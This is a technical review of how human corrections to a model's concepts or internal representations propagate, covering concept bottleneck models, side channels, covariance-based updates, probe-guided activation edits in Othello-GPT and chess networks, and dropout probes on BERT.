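In the last row, the label predictor receives the true wing value, 1, and the old channel value, 1. It computes the beak value as 1 XOR 1 = 0, meaning straight, and outputs 1 instead of 4. In every row the error grows from 1 to 3, so the squared error grows from 1 to 9. When the predictor was already right, the correction changes nothing. The expected squared error therefore rises from 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

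Localisation holds exactly here, with 1 bit on each side, but sufficiency holds only loosely. Beyond the wing, the image provides 1 bit about the answer and the channel provides about 0.53, a gap of 0.47 bits. The gap shrinks as the concept predictor improves. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the gap is 0.08 bits. If the 3 in the formula is also replaced with 30, the correction raises the error from 0.01 to 9. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the gap is arbitrarily small.

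That result is weaker than it sounds, because a larger multiplier also stretches the scale of the answers. Relative to the variance of Y, the error after correction stays below four times the predictor's error rate, so it shrinks along with the gap. But the factor by which a correction multiplies the error is the square of the multiplier, and it has no limit. The share of wrong answers is 10% both before and after correction, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would not have detected the harm.

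Even the best possible label predictor for corrected inputs would have an expected squared error of 0.81, because Z no longer identifies the beak reliably. If the channel stored U directly, the error after correction would be zero. Ordinary training does not favour that channel, because Ĉ and Z reveal the beak equally well on uncorrected images either way. The endpoint loss would favour it. The counterexample therefore shows that approximate sufficiency and localisation do not make corrections safe, but it is not an argument against the endpoint loss.

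### Why the corrected input is unfamiliar

In ordinary training, the concept predictions and the side channel always come from the same pass over the same image. When the concept predictor makes a mistake, the label predictor receives that mistake along with the channel values from the same pass, and it learns which labels usually go with such combinations. An override corrects the concept but leaves the channel values as the network computed them alongside the mistake.

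In the XOR example, a wing value of 1 with a channel value of 1 always means a straight beak during training. After the correction in the last row of the table, the same pair belongs to a bird with a hooked beak. In a real model, with dozens of concepts and perhaps hundreds of channel numbers, a correction may create a combination that no uncorrected image produces. In that case, the label predictor's output for that combination was never checked during training.

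The endpoint loss adds fully corrected combinations to training, but a person who fixes only three of fifty concepts still creates a combination that neither kind of training has covered. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can happen even without a side channel, if someone corrects a concept and leaves a related one at its old value.

### Training on partial corrections

They therefore propose a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes an answer worse. If the concepts in S are already correct and i is the next one to be corrected,

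monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

Fifty concepts can be corrected in 2⁵⁰ combinations, so training samples a few corrections at a time, from early and late in randomly ordered sequences. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictor, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting the concept predictions.

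If this loss were used alone, a label predictor could reach the minimum of zero by ignoring the concepts, because no correction would change its answer. Verghese and colleagues combine this loss with the endpoint loss, which rewards good answers from true concepts.

The first tests of the losses used artificial data with five labelled concepts, few enough to check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. The endpoint loss made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7%.

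For the test on real photographs, they drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 available for the bird dataset, with each list leaving a different amount unexplained. For each list they trained three hybrid models with a 32-number side channel: one with neither loss, one with the endpoint loss and one with both. They then corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for all three models.

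Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in models trained with neither the endpoint loss nor the monotonic loss. In models trained with only the endpoint loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss cut this share to 51.4% and reduced the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. All three kinds of model were about 78% accurate before any correction. Concept lists that left more unexplained tended to produce more partial and endpoint harm.

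The 91.2% means that harmful steps are common, but most must be small. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 means the model's probability for the right species fell by about half a percent of its earlier value. These are averages over the test photographs, so the loss on a single photograph could rise much more.

The endpoint-trained models also gained surprisingly little from having all 50 concepts corrected, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid models improved substantially. The concept labels may explain part of the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga used the majority-vote labels, while Verghese and colleagues used the annotators' noisy original labels for each photograph. Zabounidis and colleagues tried both kinds on a model without a side channel. Replacing its concept predictions with the majority-vote labels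 raised accuracy from 75% to 99%, but replacing them with the original labels lowered it from 47% to 37%. Some of the "corrections" in the 512 orders may therefore have replaced a right prediction with a wrong label, causing harm unrelated to the side channel. The comparison between training methods is safer because all three models received the same labels, but the monotonic loss may have worked partly by making the answers less sensitive to unreliable concepts.

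### Side channels on unfamiliar images

Both losses train the model on corrections to familiar kinds of image. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the image is unlike the training data, for instance because of added noise. Once every concept was corrected, a plain concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy bird photographs as on clean ones, because nothing from the noisy image then reached the label predictor. A concept embedding model remained clearly less accurate on the noisy photographs, because its extra information still came from the noisy image and no correction could replace it. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

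Their remedy relies on concept predictions becoming less certain on noisy images. Each concept gets a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, plus an adjustment computed from the image. The model multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1 bit and the adjustment disappears, while at p = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. In their experiments this made corrections more effective on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But the method depends on predictions being uncertain when they are wrong, because the adjustment stays at nearly full strength when a wrong prediction is confident.

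## Spreading a correction to related concepts and hidden layers

Suppose a concept bottleneck model mistakes a hawk for a sparrow. Its concept scores describe a small bird with a cone-shaped beak, and a person looking at the photograph changes the beak to "hooked". The label predictor then runs again with the corrected beak, but the other concepts still describe a sparrow, so it may well still predict "sparrow".

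An ordinary bottleneck computes each concept score from the image, not from other concept scores. A correction replaces one score after that step, so the others don't change. In Pearl's notation, the model treats the new value as do(beak = hooked), which implies nothing about the rest of the bird. But the person learned about the beak by looking, so the correction is also an observation, and a hooked beak makes a large body more likely. A model that ignores this needs more corrections. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary model needed an average of 13 corrections per bird photograph to go from about 68% accuracy to 90%.

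### Modelling the concepts jointly

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the network output a joint normal distribution over all the raw concept scores. It consists of a mean μ for each score and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of scores varies together. When a person corrects a set of concepts S, the model sets their scores to new values η′ and updates the others with the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution:

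new mean of the rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × Σ_S,S⁻¹ × (η′_S − μ_S)

The last bracket is how far the correction moved the scores in S, and the covariance terms convert that into a shift for every other concept.

Take two concepts, "hooked beak" and "large body". For the misread hawk, both have a mean score of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A person corrects the beak, and the model sets its score to 2, a shift of 3. The new mean for "large body" is

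−1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4

which corresponds to 80%. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the model also becomes more certain about the size. With a covariance of 0.2, the score would reach only −0.4 (40%), and with zero it would stay at −1, as in an ordinary bottleneck.

The choice of the corrected score η′ matters more here than in an ordinary bottleneck, because correcting one concept also shifts the scores of related concepts. Under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, η′ might be 2 when the model has already given the beak a 3. A person who confirmed the hooked beak would then lower its score by 1 and that of "large body" by 0.8. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the score to move towards the person's answer. They also keep it within a 99% confidence region, which for a single concept limits the move to 2.58 standard deviations, so that one correction cannot outweigh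 everything the network inferred from the image. In the earlier example, the beak's score would stop at 1.58 and that of "large body" would reach 1.06, a probability of 74%.

On bird photographs, the version of the joint model that computes a separate covariance matrix for each image had 69.9% accuracy before any correction, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concepts first, both concept and species accuracy rose faster in the joint model, especially over the first few corrections.

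Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, obtained most of this benefit without retraining the classifier. They froze a trained bottleneck model and trained only a small added module that outputs the covariances. The table gives their results on bird images, with one covariance matrix shared by all images. Each area is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrections, where 1 is perfect.

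| Model | Species accuracy before correction | Area, species accuracy | Area, concept accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.9551 | 0.9825 | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic model, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.9671 | 0.9870 | 2.3 hours |
| Added module | 68.4% | 0.9680 | 0.9859 | 0.2 hours |
| Added module, trained on corrections | 68.2% | 0.9704 | 0.9866 | 3.9 hours |

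All the areas are close to 1 because accuracy levels off well before the last correction. The added module cut the ordinary model's distance from 1 for species accuracy by 29%, or by 34% when its training included corrections. For the first few corrections, the stochastic model trained from scratch was still more accurate than the module trained without corrections. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider useful when a regulator has already approved that model.

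The same formula can update a side channel. Marcou and colleagues included the channel's unnamed numbers in the joint distribution, so correcting a beak concept shifts them too. With 22 bird concepts, their model had 68.2% accuracy before correction, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic model without a channel. Correcting all 22 concepts raised it above 90%. A linear classifier given only the 22 true values reached 84.9%, so the channel still added useful information after the corrections.

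This updating works only if the covariance exists within a single image. Concepts and channel numbers may vary together across a dataset because the network predicts both from the image, even though their covariance for any one image is near zero. Conditioning on a corrected concept then leaves the channel almost unchanged. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their main comparisons switch the endpoint loss on and off, but not the channel updating, so they do not show how much the updating adds.

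### Learning how to update the other concepts

For a given image, the Gaussian formula always converts a shift in one score into a proportional shift in another. Real relations can be less regular. A hooked beak suggests talons, for instance, unless the feet are webbed. Singhi and colleagues trained a small neural network, v, to make the update instead:

updated concept i = the person's value, if the person has corrected i; otherwise v(c̃)ᵢ

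Here c̃ is the original list of concept predictions with the person's corrections inserted. The rule prevents the network from overwriting those corrections.

Training simulates a sequence of corrections on top of a frozen bottleneck model. At each step, the procedure corrects the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, updates the rest, and uses the updated values to choose the next concept. The loss is the cross-entropy between the updated and true concepts, averaged over all steps.

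On birds, reducing the concept error tenfold took 11 corrections with realignment and 23 without it. Species accuracy reached its maximum of 93.9% after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On animal photographs, the model reached 98% accuracy after 12 corrections instead of 19.

Part of the gain comes from choosing better concepts to correct. If the update has already resolved the value for talons, the person can correct another concept next. Singhi and colleagues found much larger gains when the updated values determined the order of corrections. Realignment also depends on the order used in training. A network trained with the most uncertain concepts corrected first still helped when corrections came in random order, but less than one trained on random orders. Someone who corrects whatever they notice may therefore see smaller gains than these figures.

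### Adjusting hidden activity to fit the known labels

The methods so far update a list of concept scores. Wang, Yamaguchi and Ordonez (2017), in *Feedback-prop*, changed the hidden activity of ordinary image networks that predict many labels at once. Suppose someone knows the true values of some labels. The method measures the network's error L on those labels alone and repeatedly adjusts the activity a at a chosen layer to reduce it:

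a ← a − step size × ∂L/∂a

The network then runs forward from that layer and recomputes all its outputs, including the unknown labels, from the new activity. The weights do not change, so the method needs no retraining.

A simple case shows when this reaches another label. Suppose only one linear layer follows, so that the score of label k is w_k · a, the product of its weights and the activity. If k is present and the network gives it probability p, one step changes the activity by step size × (1 − p) × w_k. The score of another label u then changes by

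step size × (1 − p) × (w_u · w_k)

The correction reaches u only if the two labels draw on overlapping features. If w_u · w_k is negative, label u becomes less likely.

For their main test, Wang and colleagues trained networks to predict 1,000 common caption words from everyday photographs. They then supplied the true values of up to 500 words and scored predictions of the other 500 by mean average precision, where 100 is a perfect ranking. With all 500 known, the score rose from 27.09 to 29.76 for VGG-16 and from 24.05 to 26.74 for ResNet-18. With only 50 known, VGG-16 reached 27.41. These gains are modest for so many correct answers, though most of those answers were only that a word did not apply.

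Adjusting a middle layer of ResNet-18 raised its score on validation images from 24.08 to 26.80, while adjusting its last convolutional layer raised it only to 24.19. The later change probably did so little for the other labels because little shared computation remains after that layer.

### Editing a black-box classifier through a probe

Feedback-prop requires the network to have an output for the fact that someone corrects. A network that outputs only a species or a diagnosis has no output for "hooked beak". Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, got round this by training a probe on a small labelled set to read the concepts from a hidden layer. Given the original activity z and a list of desired concept values, they search for the new activity z′ that minimises

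weight × L(probe(z′), desired concepts) + distance(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe output the desired concepts, and the second keeps the edit small. The later layers then compute a new prediction from z′. In one example, a network had misclassified a grizzly bear as an otter, and editing concepts such as "fierce" and "muscle" corrected the prediction.

In the tests, the desired list combined true values for the corrected concepts with the probe's original predictions for the others. For the hawk, the search would look for activity from which the probe predicts a hooked beak but otherwise a sparrow. The correction can then affect the answer, but this target discourages changes to related concepts. Feedback-prop, by contrast, leaves the unknown labels free to change.

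Correcting the hidden layers may not change even the network's final answer, because a probe can detect information that later layers do not use. Laguna and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding, with 13 concepts such as pneumonia and fracture. Editing the hidden activity to match the true concepts did not improve these networks' predictions, although the same procedure improved predictions on bird and animal images.

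They therefore trained the later layers to respond. They define a model's intervenability as

intervenability = average of (loss before correction − loss after correction)

which is the harm measure of Verghese and colleagues with its sign reversed. Fine-tuning kept the probe and the earlier layers fixed and retrained the later layers to give the right answer from z′, with a random half of the concepts corrected each time. The fine-tuned X-ray networks then responded to corrections better than concept bottleneck models did. Even before correction, their score for telling the two classes apart rose from 0.789 to 0.808, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

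The X-ray task is an easy test of corrections. A scan with pneumonia or a fracture has a finding by definition, so the true concepts reveal much of the answer. This makes the untuned networks' failure to respond more striking and the fine-tuned networks' gains less impressive.

The edit can also go wrong in ways unrelated to the concept values. On artificial data, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 moved many edited activity patterns outside the range that real inputs had produced. On the animal data, measuring distance by angle instead of in a straight line made edits to the untuned network slightly harmful. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits may be spurious when the probe cannot predict the concepts accurately.

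### When the correlation is false for the case at hand

A shrike is a small songbird with a hooked beak. If the photograph in the Gaussian example shows a shrike, the model was wrong about the beak but right about the size. Correcting the beak raises the probability of "large body" from 27% to 80%, so an accurate correction makes the size prediction wrong, and the answer may change from one wrong species to another. An ordinary bottleneck would have left the size prediction unchanged. The person can fix the size with a second correction, but only if they notice the change. A covariance matrix computed for each image could avoid the mistake if the network had learned that hooked beaks and large bodies are less strongly linked in songbirds. A single matrix for all images cannot represent that difference.

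Tests with species-wide concept labels, like those for the birds and animals, are unlikely to reveal this problem. The 85 animal concepts occur in at most 50 combinations, so a few true values nearly determine the others. Realignment reduced the area under the concept-error curve from 4.26 to 1.13 on animals, but only from 1.59 to 1.52 on photographs of faces, which are labelled individually. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the face dataset's fewer and noisier concepts, but the difference in labelling probably matters too.

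Even on the animal photographs, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections slightly worsened their model's concept predictions before further corrections improved them. A stochastic model without a side channel showed a similar dip when it had all 85 concepts. Corrections that spread in the wrong direction would produce this pattern, but Marcou and colleagues did not trace the cause.

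Researchers have tested models after breaking correlations that held in training, but mostly correlations between the answer and a concept or background. In one test from *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), beds appeared mostly with cats in the training photographs and with dogs in the test photographs. Setting the "cat" concept to zero reduced a linear bottleneck model's accuracy on beds to 0, because the model had relied on cats to recognise beds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used bird photographs whose backgrounds predicted the species only during training. When every concept was corrected, their model, which reduces image-based adjustments for uncertain concepts, was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained on corrections. Neither test measures how a correction spreads from one concept to another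 when their correlation no longer holds.

One possible safeguard is to allow only causal links between concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that arranges concepts in a graph intended to match real causes. All odd digits were green in its training images, but all even digits were green in the test images. Correcting the digit's identity raised the model's accuracy at telling odd from even to about 90%, the largest improvement among the models compared, because the graph kept colour separate from the answer.

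For the birds, however, this safeguard would also remove the useful link. Hooked beaks and large bodies go together because hawks have both, not because the beak causes the size, so a strictly causal model would leave the hawk's size uncorrected as well as the shrike's. Whether to use such a model depends on how often the correlation holds in the cases people correct, and those cases may be unusual because the model got them wrong.

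Training on corrections does not solve this problem either, because the monotonic loss penalises a correction that makes the answer worse, but not one that makes another concept wrong. Wrong corrections also spread, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their method does not yet account for a person's uncertainty. However, their covariance matrix lists the links between concepts, so someone who knows about shrikes could weaken the link between beak and size by hand.

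## Editing the board inside a network that plays Othello

In the image experiments, researchers mostly judged a correction by whether the final answer became more accurate. Othello allows a stricter test because its rules determine which moves are legal on any board. If someone edits a network's representation of one square, we know exactly how its predictions should change. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Emergent World Representations* on a network that had never been shown a board.

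### Learning the board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers, whose "words" are the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the games were random, it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began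 with one of the four opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Next, they trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity at the latest move. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. The board could be decoded from the network's activity, but that alone doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves.

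### Changing one disc

Suppose it is black's turn, C4 is empty, D4 has a white disc and E4 has a black disc. Black can play C4 because that traps the white disc. If D4 were black, C4 would trap nothing along this row, so it would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction.

To make the network treat D4 as black, Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the network on the moves so far, stop at a chosen layer, and take the activity x at the latest move.
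2. Measure the error between the board that the probe reads from x and the desired board, which differs only at D4.
3. Adjust the activity in small steps that reduce this error, as in feedback-prop, until the probe reports a black disc.
4. Run the next layer on the adjusted activity, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

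If the edited board has eight legal moves, the network's eight most probable moves count as its prediction. An error is either an illegal move on that list or a legal move missing from it. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors.

On 1,000 edited boards that could occur in a real game, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. After the edit, the average was 0.12. Since errors come in pairs, at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

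Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. For these, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so at least 97% were exactly right. This result is more impressive because the training games cannot have contained any of these boards. An override can mislead an image classifier by creating an unfamiliar combination of inputs, but this network still applied the rules correctly almost always.

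### Why the layer matters

Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit at every layer through layer 8. A single edit in the middle of the network is unreliable because the old board is still represented elsewhere, including in the unedited activity from earlier moves, which later layers can use to recompute the original colour. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4 at layer 5, and by the next layer the probe's output had returned to the old colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour stayed.

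Starting the edit too late fails for a different reason. An edit in the deepest layers can still change the probe's output, but too few layers remain to recompute the legal moves, so the predictions still fit the old board. This is the same failure as in the car whose screen changed to "pedestrian" while its planned path stayed the same.

Starting before layer 4 also worked less well. Li and colleagues attribute this to the early layers not yet representing the board reliably. The probes were wrong 11.3% of the time after the first layer and 3.4% after the fourth.

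### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a much simpler edit works. The network plays both sides, and the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty.

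A little arithmetic explains the gap. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read m directly, but it cannot multiply m by t. The probes with a hidden layer could, which is probably why Li and colleagues needed them.

With a linear probe, the edit is a single addition at each layer:

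x ← x + strength × direction

The direction is the list of weights that the probe uses to detect, say, "D4 is mine". Nanda and colleagues added it at all eight layers. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, and repeated the test on positions after move 30. In a further test, they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
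|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract "flipped" from a disc just turned over | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last edit targeted an event instead of the board. It still moved the predictions in the right direction but left more errors, perhaps because it did not directly change the recorded colour of the disc.

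Here too, the network changed its predictions only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains available, or that the network repairs its own computation after an intervention. Single-layer edits sometimes work, though. In *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, an earlier write-up of the work, Nanda reversed the "mine" coordinate after one middle layer, and in several examples the predicted moves changed as intended. One case worked only after Nanda moved the edit a layer earlier, and changing two discs at once had a weaker effect.

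Later work supports describing the board in relative terms, as "mine" and "yours". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Othello probes with summaries of the move list that ignore flips, such as who first played on each square. The evidence that the network represents more than these summaries was strongest for "mine" and "yours".

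Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited several squares at once and again reduced the errors to nearly zero, but they tried every combination of strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each test position. Their result shows that a suitable combination usually exists, but does not show that one fixed setting works everywhere. Someone correcting a live system would need such a setting, or a way to choose the strengths without already knowing the right output.

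### Changing which rules apply

A network can also represent which game it is playing. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may place a disc next to any of their own.

Editing a disc worked much as before, with every edit applied at the same strength. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as directions from that game's own probe, so the two games apparently share one record of the board.

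Chawla and colleagues then edited the network's representation of which rules applied, using openings that were legal in both games. For the partial-flip variant, an edit at layer 5 shifted the predicted moves towards that variant, while edits at earlier or later layers had little effect. The edits hardly changed another downstream output, the variant's board as decoded by a probe, even on squares where the two games' boards differed.

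For the variant with disappearing discs, the same kind of edit had essentially no effect at layer 5 but worked at layers 2 and 3. An edit at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the variant's board probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%.

The difference comes from training. Many openings fit both ordinary Othello and the partial-flip variant, so the network benefits from keeping both possible boards and selecting one later. Games with disappearing discs soon contain a move that is illegal in ordinary Othello, and only about 19 in 20 million would still be ambiguous at move 10. When a longer opening is still ambiguous, the network therefore selects ordinary Othello in its early layers and its representation of the other board deteriorates, all before an edit at layer 5. The right layer for a correction thus depends on when the network resolves the particular ambiguity, so a layer that works for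 one correction may be useless for another.

### Which outputs the edits changed

The main experiments measured one output, the set of legal next moves. Counting the most probable moves hides some weakness in the network's response to an edit. In Nanda's early examples, moves that became legal through the edit tended to receive lower scores than moves that were legal before and after it.

In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top-ranked move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. They did not test whether the edits led to good moves for the new position.

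Li and colleagues also did not report how often editing one square changed the other 63. They acknowledge that an edit might cause such unintended changes, and they tried penalising them, but this did not clearly reduce the errors in the predicted moves.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they do not show what happens after the next move. The researchers edited activity only at the latest move and stopped once they had the next prediction. If the game continued, the list of moves would still imply the old board. A commenter on a later post about Othello-GPT points out that the finished board exists only in the later layers, so the early layers cannot read it when they process the next move. The network therefore has to compute much of the board again, and an edit might well fade within a move or two unless someone repeated it.

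### A board or a collection of local rules

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, argues that the network has no single procedure for working out the board and seems instead to combine many rules about small areas. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

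Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons in the network that respond almost exactly when certain patterns of discs make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%. Switching them off in the final layer raised it by 15%, so neurons there seem to suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted.

This objection is consistent with the editing results, because the network could compute the board with hundreds of local rules and then use hundreds more to find the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the same two stages, with the network first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. A correction still spreads if all the rules in the second stage use the edited board. Rules that go straight from the list of moves to an answer would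 form a side channel that bypasses the correction.

There is some evidence for a shortcut of this kind. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where they could read the complete board with the first layer where they could read the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler calculation may be enough.

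Yet the edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Perhaps the shortcut supplies a first guess, which later layers revise using the board. But Nanda and colleagues did not limit this test to positions where the legal moves had appeared first, so it may understate how often the shortcut blocks a correction.

A network can treat the same board differently depending on how the game reached it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a study by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games, which was used for most of the editing results, did not have this problem to the same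 degree. But Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by what a network represents internally, and does not infer one from accurate behaviour. Vafa and colleagues test behaviour across different sequences. A network can meet the definition and still fail this test. That failure matters for corrections, because an edit that works after one sequence of moves may not work after another that leads to the same board.

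### Chess networks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that its network represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of the current move depends heavily on these representations.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, are more sceptical. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and tested them against opponents that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but the strongest opponent could force many of them into an illegal move in nearly every game.

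Another opponent chose moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have been an effective way to make it predict illegal moves, but it was often less effective than playing at random. When it did succeed against networks trained on the largest datasets, the probe's board was usually still accurate enough to rule out the illegal move, which was legal on that board in only 2% to 19% of cases.

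Balogh and Jelasity also measured which changes to the last layer's activity would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the error in move prediction. The directions of these changes were almost unrelated. Training the networks on the probe's task as well made little difference to how often they could be forced into illegal moves. They conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves.

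That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, and by then a network may already have used the board and stored the resulting move separately. Editing only the deepest layers fails in Othello-GPT too, even though edits that start in the middle succeed. The chess results show that a network can have a largely correct board and still predict an illegal move. Testing whether its predictions would change with that board would require editing the board in the middle layers, which they did not do.

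## Language models that store the same information in several places

In Othello-GPT, an edit to one layer often faded because the old board was still present elsewhere in the network. The same problem can occur within one layer of a language model, where a list of numbers may contain the same information twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) studied this using sentence structure.

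"The girl saw the boy with the telescope" has two readings, because either child could have the telescope. A model that answers "Who had the telescope?" has to favour one reading, and researchers can try to override that choice by editing the model's internal activity.

Suppose that activity includes two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Both are +1 if the boy has the telescope and −1 if the girl has it, and the later layers compute the answer from z₁ alone. A probe could learn the reading from either number. Say it learns

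probe score = 0 × z₁ + 1 × z₂

Someone then adjusts the activity in small steps until the probe outputs "girl". Only z₂ affects the probe's score, so only z₂ changes, and the model still answers "the boy". The edit changed a copy that the model does not use for its answer, so this result does not show that the model ignores sentence structure.

### Hiding part of the probe's input

Tucker and colleagues trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the activity in each training round. A probe that relies only on z₂ fails whenever z₂ is hidden, so it learns to use both z₁ and z₂, perhaps with a weight of 0.5 each. An edit guided by this probe also changes z₁, which changes the model's answer.

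They first checked whether real models have such copies. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, represents each word with 768 numbers at every layer. They estimated how much information the fourth layer's numbers contain about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and all 768 together only 2.7. If the two halves had held separate information, the total would have been about 4.8.

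One kind of probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, and another predicted the distance between pairs of words. Tucker and colleagues used both kinds to edit four versions of BERT: the original, one for answering questions, and two for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The original model filled the gap before "tall" in sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall". "Were" fits better if the man saw both, and "was" fits better if "the dog" starts a new clause. Edits guided by ordinary distance probes shifted the model's choice in the right direction, but those guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. Edits had much larger effects when the probes guiding them were trained with 40% of their input hidden.

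A typical test for the question-answering model was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Some of the same researchers had earlier found no sign that this kind of model used sentence structure. Dropout probes revealed a clear effect, although it was weaker for the telescope sentences and relative clauses.

Probes with dropout were worse at recovering sentence structure but more useful for editing. Tucker and colleagues compared edits that left the probes with the same error, but these edits may have differed in size. Some of the extra effect from using dropout could therefore come from larger edits, though size alone would not explain why the answers moved towards the intended reading.

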